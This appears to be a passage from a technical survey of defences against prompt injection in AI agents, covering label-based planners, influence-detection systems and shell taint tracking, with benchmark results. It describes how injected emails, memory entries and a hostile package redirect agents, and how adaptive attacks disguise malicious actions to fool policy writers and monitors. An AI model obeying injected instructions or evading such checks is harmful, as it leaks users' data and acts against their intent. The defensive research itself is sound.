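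Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner cannot decide whether to create the event without some information from the emails, but reading them would make its context untrusted. FIDES lets the planner restrict the form of the answer instead:

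1. The planner requests the emails, and the application stores their contents in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. If it is no, the task is finished.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. This answer goes into another variable, which the planner does not read.
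5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable.

The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the restriction in step 2 through constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that fit the required format. Even an injection that took complete control of the model could therefore produce only a yes or a no.

FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, ordering the types by how much information they can carry:

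yes or no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email carries at most about 1.6. An operator can write a policy that lets a consequential call depend on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

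A restricted answer can still be wrong, and the risk depends on the action that follows as well as on the number of bits in the answer. An injection could make the quarantined model report a meeting request that does not exist, and the agent would then create an event with whatever details the attacker supplied. This does little harm, since anyone who can email the user could request a meeting anyway. A false yes would do much more harm if it led the agent to approve a payment.

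Restricted answers are also the least tested part of the design. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they evaluated because they considered it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, and Microsoft mentions it only as future work.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested three planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The basic planner reads every tool result. The variables-only planner never reads hidden text and has no quarantined model. FIDES has one and can also read variables in full. The attacks were a fixed set that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. The results below date from 2025 and use GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of user tasks completed when no attack was present.

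| Planner | Label checks | Actual injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only | No | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Variables only | Yes | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

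The counts of successful injections exclude cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or that did no real harm. Before these exclusions, the counts were 160 against the basic planner, 23 against FIDES without checks and 3 against FIDES with checks.

The checks stopped every attack even on the basic planner, so hiding text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. Without the checks, FIDES allowed 21 injections because the planner could still read a hidden email and then follow the instructions in it.

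With GPT-4o, hiding text recovered only about a fifth of the utility lost to the checks. When the four environments are weighted equally, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic planner with checks and 84% for the basic planner without them. Under attack, the average for the basic planner without checks fell to 72%, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50%.

FIDES did worse than the basic planner with checks only in the travel environment. Many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they don't leak private data, so the basic planner could use them freely, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the basic planner with checks doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

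Even a perfect model would fail some tasks under these policies. Based on how they sorted the tasks, Costa and colleagues calculate that FIDES should be able to complete 95% of office tasks, 90% of travel tasks and about 57% of banking and Slack tasks. GPT-4o was already close to this limit in banking, so a better model would help mainly with office work and travel.

An agent can occasionally complete a task by guessing instead of reading the untrusted text it would normally need. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden transaction descriptions. The checks allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, but a large payment is weak evidence of fraud.

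The absence of successful attacks depended on accurate labels, which were easy to assign in the test. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no injection could arrive in a field labelled trusted. A real operator does not know in advance where attacks will appear, and an attacker could look for a source the operator had wrongly labelled trusted.

### Repeats with newer models

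In February 2026, several of the same researchers returned to FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They measured its utility with newer models and added PRUDENTIA, a version that tells the planner what the labels and policies are. Before PRUDENTIA's planner reads a hidden variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

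They also counted how often the agent needed the user's approval for a call that failed a check. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with no approvals and with as many as it needed.

| Model | FIDES, no approvals | FIDES, unlimited approvals | PRUDENTIA, no approvals | PRUDENTIA, unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
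| o4-mini | 53.2% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Without approvals, FIDES improved only slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while PRUDENTIA improved by 30 percentage points, probably because planning around the policies is hard and GPT-4o did it badly. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about 7 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 41 for FIDES. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

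Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much label checks reduce task completion. Those studies compared a protected agent that never asked for help with an unprotected one that could take any action. Many products instead ask the user before every consequential action. An ordinary GPT-5 agent that did this completed 72.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals but only 35.1% with none. PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with them. The argument is weaker for the many users who turn off permission prompts, since they would notice only the blocked tasks.

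The researchers did not repeat the AgentDojo attacks on the newer models. They reasoned that the checks would block harmful calls and that users would reject any they were asked to approve. The second assumption is doubtful because testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. That doubt does not affect the results without approvals, where the application blocks any call that fails a check.

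PRUDENTIA was tested against attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Between 15% and 61% of injections diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the site and the model, while none diverted PRUDENTIA. These tasks were easy to protect because the user only wanted to leave a comment or upvote a post, and the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

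The extra model calls make these systems more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as an ordinary agent with label checks, and PRUDENTIA cost 3.8 to 10.3 times as much. But the most expensive combination averaged about six cents a task.

### Corrupted summaries and blocked tasks

An injection can still corrupt the quarantined model's summary even when the untrusted text is hidden from the planner. The planner sends the summary without processing its text, so it would not detect even an empty one. A more careful attacker could insert a false claim that a late project is on schedule, which might lead the manager to make a bad decision.

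An operator could prevent this by requiring the message body to be trusted as well as the recipient, but then the agent could not send summaries of untrusted emails. CaMeL is a related system in which one model plans from the user's request, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the application checks each value's origin before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final output either.

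The checks also block some legitimate tasks. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. The file is untrusted, so once the planner has read it, the checks block the payment. A yes-or-no answer doesn't help when the instructions could be almost anything. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), calls such tasks the deepest open problem for defences of this kind, because nobody has worked out which of them an agent can perform securely.

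PRUDENTIA asks the user to endorse untrusted text before the planner reads it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten entries, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the planner read the email without an endorsement, the user would have to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the application relabels it as trusted and the agent can complete all ten entries without asking again. This saves the user time, but the user has to read the whole list carefully, because the endorsement would also cover an eleventh entry added by a stranger.

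### Rules for releasing data

Declassification, the release of private data, raises different questions from endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of PRUDENTIA because whether to share private data usually depends on who will receive it and why. A user might be happy to send a medical report to a doctor but not to an employer, so PRUDENTIA prompts the user about each call instead of relying on one decision about the report.

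Kravchenko and colleagues automate part of this process. When a check blocks a call, their system searches the operator's registered exceptions for one that would let the task continue, so the agent can recover from some blocks without interrupting the user.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a rule based on the task in *SafeFlow*, a defence for groups of agents that work together. They give the example of a request to read an SSH configuration file, extract a token from it and email the token to an outside address. One agent reads the file, another extracts the token and a third prepares the email. Each step might look reasonable by itself. SafeFlow copies the labels from agent to agent, so the email still carries a label for credentials, and it holds back the sending step until it has examined the whole chain. It then releases the email only if all of these conditions hold:

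- The user's task requires the action.
- The task authorises the target, such as the recipient of the email.
- The action does not match a forbidden pattern, such as credentials going to an outside recipient.

A model can identify evidence that these conditions are met, but its explanation cannot remove a label. Even if an injection led the model to conclude that sending the token was harmless, that alone would not release the token.

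The third condition makes SafeFlow stricter than FIDES in one respect. FIDES can let a user email a private file to a lawyer, as in the earlier example. As written, SafeFlow's rule would block that email because it sends private data to an outside recipient.

On 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed fell from about 95% to 91%. Dai and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that disguised sensitive data, divided the work differently between agents or obscured the tool and its target. These succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 84% to 88% without a defence.

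SafeFlow's rules are fixed, but a model helps decide which labels apply. If the model fails to recognise that a file contains credentials, the forbidden pattern won't match. The system can also fail if its records do not connect the agent that read the file with the agent that sends the email. These weaknesses help explain why some attacks succeeded. The results are not directly comparable with those for FIDES, because many of SafeFlow's test cases involve a user who asks for something harmful, while FIDES assumes that the user is trustworthy.

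Expanding the set from 7 labels to 14, with separate labels for payments and public posts, reduced attack success from 12.7% to 8.9% but raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 7.4%.

Another option is to have a separate model judge the agent's consequential tool calls. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether each of these calls follows from what the user wanted, and can then allow it, give the agent feedback, ask the user or block it. Across six benchmarks and three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, it reduced attack success by 71.5% to 86.3%, while utility stayed within the margin of error of that of unprotected agents. This approach can handle requests that no fixed rule anticipated, but some attacks still succeeded with every model.

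### An adaptive test of Progent

Researchers have tested FIDES, PRUDENTIA and most similar systems only against fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against permission policies. Progent doesn't hide text from the planner or track where an argument's data came from. Its checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the policies and can loosen them after reading tool results.

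The adaptive attack targeted the policy writer. The injected text described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the policy writer to add it to the permitted calls. The agent and the policy writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows the average of three runs. The last two columns give the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack.

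| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. The office results don't measure the defence's effect, because no attack succeeded there even without it. In banking and Slack alone, the average fell from 38.7% to 6.4%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 4.0% of the time.

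Progent's protection cut the number of completed tasks by more than half in Slack and by about half in the office environment, but did not change utility in banking. Each task also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The adaptive attack may have failed because it was weak. Its wording had to make the action look harmless to the policy writer and still get the agent to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote a single template by hand, without the automatic refinement used in the attacks that defeated the text detectors.

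The test also used only the first eight user tasks in each environment and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how Progent would do on others. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds its own products on this type of defence.

Other evidence supports this. Progent's developers reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, and most defences that restrict actions also held up fairly well in AutoDojo's broader test. These results don't establish how well Progent would resist an attack that stays within the permitted calls, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next experiment. If the user's task already allows the agent to post in a Slack channel, an attacker would not need to change the policy to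 get a false message posted there.

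## Measuring whether untrusted text influenced an action

Label checks on an ordinary agent assume that everything in the context influenced every later call, so they block many calls that untrusted text did not influence. An application could instead search each call for wording from the untrusted text and trust the calls that contain none, but this would miss many calls that the text did influence.

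*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways untrusted text can affect a call without its wording appearing in the call. The model may paraphrase the text or act on it without repeating any of it. For example, an email claiming that a project is over could lead an agent to delete the project's folder with a call that contains only the folder's name. The agent may also save the text in memory and act on it in a later session, when the original email is no longer in the context. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate whether untrusted text influenced a call.

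### Selecting the context that matters to a call

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, keep the label checks but apply them to less of the conversation. Their system works like this:

1. The application divides the conversation into regions, such as a single email, each with its own label.
2. A screener reads the whole conversation and selects the regions that the next call needs.
3. The application joins the labels of the selected regions only.
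4. It hides any region with a more restrictive label than the result.
5. The agent's model writes the call from what remains.
6. The application checks the joined label against the policy and asks the user if the call fails.

Suppose an assistant has read an outsider's email, and the user then asks it to send the manager a meeting date that the user typed earlier. The conservative rule treats the call that sends the date as untrusted because the assistant has read the email. The screener, however, should select only the user's messages, so the application hides the email and the call passes.

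The fourth step limits the damage from a bad selection. If the screener overlooks the email, the agent cannot read it either, and if the screener selects it unnecessarily, the user gets an extra approval request. Either mistake can disrupt the task, but neither lets an injection in the email produce a call labelled trusted.

One version of the screener uses a second language model to identify which regions matter. Another uses a small open model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each word of the output depends on each part of the input. This version can score a call only after the agent has drafted it. The researchers trained this version on 40 AgentDojo test cases, and it classified 81% of held-out examples correctly.

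With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. One other attack got through because it was in text labelled trusted. Utility under attack fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention-based one. Without an attack, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The agent did worst in the Slack environment, where it completed 22% and 33% of tasks. Many of those tasks depend on untrusted web pages, so even a perfect screener would have to select those pages. The application skipped blocked calls in this test, but users could have rescued some tasks by approving the calls.

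Identifying the right regions was harder than these results suggest. In a separate test with 37 tasks involving private data, the language-model screener produced exactly the right label for 70% of calls. The attention-based screener did so for 57%, no better than assuming that every call used all the private data. Both still reduced unnecessary requests for approval, which fell from 30%, when the system always asked, to 8% and 16% respectively. On banking tasks, the language-model screener roughly doubled the cost and running time.

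### Looking for traces in a finished run

NeuroTaint, the system built by Cai and colleagues, hides nothing from the agent. It examines the record of a finished run and looks for signs that untrusted text affected each consequential call. It tries the simplest comparisons first:

1. **Marker.** When a tool returns text, NeuroTaint appends a unique string. If the string appears in a later call, the agent copied it from that text.
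2. **Overlap.** NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that the text and the call share in the same order, allowing gaps. It flags the call if this sequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter of the two.
3. **Meaning.** A small model converts the text and the call into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. NeuroTaint normally flags a similarity of 0.60 or more, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.
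4. **Fragments.** NeuroTaint compares the call with pieces of the text, because one injected paragraph barely affects the meaning of a long page.
5. **Counterfactual question.** If nothing has matched, NeuroTaint replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, it flags the call.

The last step uses another model to predict what the agent would have done, rather than running the agent again. That model also outputs a confidence score, which may not match how often its predictions are right.

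If the assistant paraphrases the outsider's project update in its summary for the manager, the third or fourth comparison should find the link. The update did influence the summary, but the user wanted it to. NeuroTaint leaves a reviewer to judge whether the influence was wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 203 flagged cases and blocked 179 of the 187 with real influence and none of the 16 false alarms.

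### Influence through memory

A system has to record where stored text came from to connect a later action with an earlier source. NeuroTaint saves a label with each memory and restores it in the next session. In one example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day, and the user asks for an operations report on the fourth. Retrieving the forecast does not trigger an alert. When the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint compares the text with the forecast and traces the figures back to the original document.

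Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a single hostile memory can affect an agent for a long time. They found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks through memory. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows planted content through storage, later use and removal in 310 tests. Every combination of agent and model it tested was susceptible.

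NeuroTaint found the link between untrusted text and the agent's action in 28 of 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents. It would report a harmful action only after the agent had taken it, but the report could still help an operator find the memory responsible and delete it before it affects another session.

### NeuroTaint on its own benchmark

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to measure this kind of detection. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and untrusted text is designed to influence a consequential call in 200 of them. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, the planner that keeps untrusted text in variables.

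| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of influence detected (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of cases detected) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

This comparison favours NeuroTaint. Its developers wrote the scenarios around the kinds of influence it looks for, and two of those developers checked the labels. FIDES was designed to enforce a policy before a call runs, not to explain afterwards which text mattered, so it deliberately assumes influence wherever influence is possible.

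The baseline also seems weaker than FIDES. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. Leaving those out raises its F1 to 0.58, while NeuroTaint's stays at 0.93. The baseline also caught only 5 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents, partly because its labels disappeared when a session ended. In Costa and colleagues' published rules for FIDES, stored data keeps its label. A more faithful version of FIDES would probably miss far fewer cases but raise even more false alarms.

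Comparing meanings can cause false alarms when a call is about the same topic as the untrusted text but does not depend on it. Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios of this kind, and it got all 14 such scenarios wrong. In the email example, a colleague and an outsider might both describe the same project. A summary based only on the colleague's report would then look as though it also came from the outsider.

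NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm in the 140 ordinary harmless scenarios, but the test settings may partly explain this. According to the paper, "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this means harmless scenarios had a stricter threshold, the test made false alarms less likely, and an operator could not set thresholds this way without knowing which runs were harmless.

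NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they don't measure how well either system traces influence.

### A counterfactual test before the call

A check has to run before the call if it is to prevent harm. The counterfactual test in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this, and it runs the agent's model again instead of asking another model to predict the result:

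1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the application holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the untrusted text to keep its facts but weaken its power to direct the agent. For example, it turns a command into a statement that the text recommends something. The strictest setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
3. The agent's model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next calls again.
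4. If the new proposal includes the same tool with the same arguments, the original call passes. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If the tool is missing, the call fails.
5. The application runs calls that pass, using their original arguments, and blocks the rest.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small differences in planning from accumulating. Giving the agent the rewritten text from the start, instead of using it only for checking, loses useful detail. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.6% to 61.8%.

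The table shows how the test might go in the email example, next to a simpler test that removes the outsider's email altogether.

| User's request | Original call | Call with the email removed | Call with the email rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the manager a summary | Private message to the outsider | Summary to the manager | Summary to the manager |
| Send the manager a summary | Summary to the manager | Shorter summary to the manager | Summary to the manager |
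| Send a summary to the person named in the outsider's email | Summary to Dana | None, because the agent has no name | Summary to Dana |

In the first row, the injection worked. The private message disappears under either test, so the application blocks it. In the second row, the email affects only the contents of the summary, so the call should pass.

In the third row, the email determines the recipient, as the user asked. Without the email, the agent doesn't make the call, so the simpler test would block a legitimate action. AttriGuard would allow it, because the rewritten email still contains Dana's name and the user's request gives the agent a reason to use it.

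AttriGuard would also allow the summary to go to an attacker if the attacker's email named them as the recipient. No test of influence can distinguish these cases, since the email has the same effect in both. He et al. exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the harmful action or its target. They include partial delegation, such as a request to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language may then determine which of the two gets the email, but the page may not add Carol as a recipient.

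### Removing the user's request instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the test by replacing the user's request with a neutral prompt and keeping the tool results. If the agent still makes nearly the same call, the tool results must have caused it. Without the user's request, the injected email would still lead the assistant to send a private message to the outsider, but the assistant would have no reason to write to the manager.

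With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also flagged nine of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms identified real risks because nobody had verified the instructions. That would justify a warning, but blocking the tasks automatically means refusing what the user explicitly asked for.

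Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the influence of both the request and the untrusted text. For a proposed call *Y* in a context *C*, the influence of a passage *X* is

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*),

where P is the probability that a model would make the call. In the default setting, the system intervenes if any untrusted passage has more influence than the user's request.

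Suppose the private message to the outsider has a probability of 0.8 in the full context, 0.6 without the user's request and 0.001 without the outsider's email. The request's influence is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.3, and the email's is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 6.7. The system intervenes because the email has much more influence than the request. For a normal summary to the manager, the request should have much more influence than the email.

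Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller open model. When it intervenes, a language model removes instructions from the suspicious passage. CausalArmor also deletes the agent's reasoning after that passage, because the agent may already have adopted the attacker's goal. It then asks the agent for a new call. Unlike blocking, this lets a legitimate task continue if the cleaned passage still contains the necessary facts.

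In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite the product catalogue, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapted to the conversation but did not search for weaknesses in CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a test that removes one passage at a time could miss influence spread across several.

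### Results under adaptive attack

Against four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate to zero with every model tested. He and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on 61 randomly chosen cases. The automated attacker knew how the defence worked, received information about its decisions and had up to 200 attempts per case. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, including PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions:

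| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

With Llama 3.3 70B, the adaptive attack succeeded against AttriGuard 9.8% of the time.

The extra attempts did not help against AttriGuard, which is good evidence that the attacker had not just run out of time. But 6.6% is only four of 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. The test also used only one automated attack method. People beat an automated attacker in a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, and nobody has reported a similar contest against AttriGuard.

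The attack success rate reported for MELON depends heavily on how success is counted. Nasr and colleagues had people attack MELON in one AgentDojo scenario, using six model configurations. Between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% without a defence. The table gives 82.0%, but it counts a case as a success if any of 200 attempts worked. An attack that works 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

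All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. An agent doing research could reasonably visit a site that a document mentions, so the tool call still seemed to follow from the user's request. Sending money to a stranger would be harder to justify as part of an ordinary task. AttriGuard is therefore likely to be weakest where users give agents open-ended work.

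AttriGuard used its strictest rewriting in the adaptive test but a milder setting in the main utility tests. In a comparison using GPT-4.1 mini, the strictest setting reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.6% to 67.6%. An even milder setting raised it to 76.5% but let 12.2% of fixed attacks succeed.

### Estimates in place of guarantees

The case for estimating influence is that it lets agents complete more of their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no attack, an agent protected by AttriGuard completed 67.4% of tasks, while one protected by CaMeL, which plans without reading untrusted text, completed 38.0%. Both defenses stopped every fixed attack. In a test under attack, tasks took an average of 32 seconds with AttriGuard, 165 with CaMeL and 11 with no defense.

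Measuring influence gives a weaker kind of protection than the conservative rule. That rule applies whether or not the untrusted text mattered, so an attacker can't avoid it by making the text seem irrelevant. If the labels are right, the policy holds however clever the attacker is. RTBAS keeps most of this protection by hiding from the agent whatever its screener leaves out. AttriGuard, MELON and CausalArmor let the agent read everything, so if they underestimate the influence of an injection, the harmful call goes ahead. He et al. describe AttriGuard as "not provably robust".

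Kim and colleagues do prove a limit on the chance of a successful attack, but it depends on how the models behave. For a task with *T* steps and *M* possible malicious actions, the chance is at most

*T* × *M* × e^−(β + γ).

Here β is the margin by which the model prefers the right action once the suspicious text is removed, and γ is the extra margin from cleaning that text. With 10 steps, five malicious actions and a combined margin of 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With a margin of 3, the formula gives about 2.5, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The experiments suggest that the margins are usually positive, but they cannot establish a minimum margin for future attack text.

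Estimates can also wrongly attribute a legitimate call to untrusted text. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need as many as 18 tool calls, and AttriGuard has to approve each one. If it passed 98% of legitimate calls, and its mistakes were independent, it would block at least one legitimate call in about 30% of 18-call tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of travel tasks completed fell by roughly 20%, which the researchers attribute to the model proposing different calls when they ran it again.

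He et al. suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it. This would let many legitimate tasks continue that would otherwise be blocked, and the user would see far fewer requests than if the agent asked about everything. It would not stop an attack that the test failed to flag, because the user would never see that call. Kim et al. also recommend requiring confirmation for high-risk actions and limiting which tools the agent can use.

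## Taint tracking through shell commands and files

Label checks work best when the application can predict what a tool call will do. A mail tool, for example, sends one message to the recipients named in the call. But coding agents do much of their work through the shell, where a single call can start any program on the machine. The application cannot determine from the command which files that program will read or which servers it will contact.

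### Why the text of a command is not enough

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. The second copies a confidential inventory over the report. The third is identical to the first, but it would now upload the inventory. A filter that examines only the text of each command has to treat the first and third alike, so it will either block a harmless upload or allow a leak.

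Some commands depend on content that does not appear in them. A command that downloads and runs a script, for example, depends on what the server sends. An agent can also get the same effect in many ways. If a filter blocks the usual delete command, the agent can delete the file from Python instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that filters on command text contributed to 52 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files.

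Static analysis can predict some of these effects. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues simulate a script with symbols in place of unknown values. Their analyser found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. One of the bugs could make a 2015 updater for the games service Steam delete every file the user was able to change if a variable was empty. However, the analyser is designed to find accidental bugs. It assumes that conditions are otherwise normal, and it relies on written descriptions of what each outside program does. An attacker's program would not come with an accurate description.

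### How Flowsh runs a command

Researchers at Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA take a different approach. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that judges a command by what it does as it runs:

1. Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox. The command's label is initially the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command opens, including files opened by other programs it starts. Flowsh joins the labels of those files into the command's label.
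3. All network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. When the command contacts a server, Flowsh joins in the server's label before any data arrives.
4. Before forwarding a request, the proxy checks whether the policy allows data with the current label to go to that server.
5. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a separate layer. The command can read its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
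6. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the changed files against the final label. If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise it asks the user.
7. Flowsh gives the final label to the changed files and to the output that it returns to the agent.

The final label is

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels of all files opened ⊔ labels of all servers contacted,

where ⊔ is the join from the earlier label rules. If a command downloads a script from an untrusted site and runs it, everything the script writes is untrusted, whatever the script contained.

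Flowsh treats files and requests differently because it can discard a file change but cannot undo a request once it is sent. Even a request to read a page counts as sending data, since the address can contain a secret. When the proxy refuses a request, the command continues without it, and the agent receives an approval number for the refused connection. The agent can submit that number with its next command, and Flowsh then prompts the user before running that command.

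The user has to accept or reject all of a command's file changes together, because applying only some of them could leave the files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and then update the name in a protected settings file. Rejecting one bad change therefore also discards the good ones.

Flowsh stores labels in the extra attributes that Linux can attach to a file, so they last beyond the session. If an agent saves notes from a stranger's website and the user later starts a new session, that session begins with a trusted context, but any command that opens the notes becomes untrusted. Renaming the notes does not remove the label, and programs inside the sandbox cannot change it.

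Holding back file changes is an older idea. Sun, in *One Way Isolation*, described an environment in which people could run untrusted software, inspect what it had changed, and keep or discard the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses a file system called YoloFS to apply this idea to agents. YoloFS shows the agent the effects of each command and leaves the final decision to the user. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Because YoloFS has no taint labels, the user reviews all the remaining changes at the end, whereas with Flowsh the user reviews only those that break the policy.

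### A downloaded paper and a hostile package

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to find published work on a topic and compare it with a confidential project. The agent searches the web, downloads several papers and reads the project's design document. One paper contains an injected claim that the comparison requires acme-compare, a package that comes from the attacker. Installing the package changes a protected folder, and running it sends the design document to the attacker's server.

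| Protection | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approval of each command | The user gets a series of prompts that do not mention the leak, and approves the harmful command along with the rest |
| Loose sandbox | The agent installs and runs the package, and the attacker gets the document |
| Strict sandbox | The attack fails, but the agent cannot complete the comparison either |
| Flowsh | The harmless commands run without approval, and Flowsh asks about the package, with a warning about the protected folder and the possible leak |

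Reading the paper made the agent's context untrusted, and the policy does not let an untrusted command change the protected folder, so Flowsh does not have to recognise the package as malicious. If the user approved the installation anyway, Flowsh would check again when the package tried to send the document, because the command would then be both untrusted and private.

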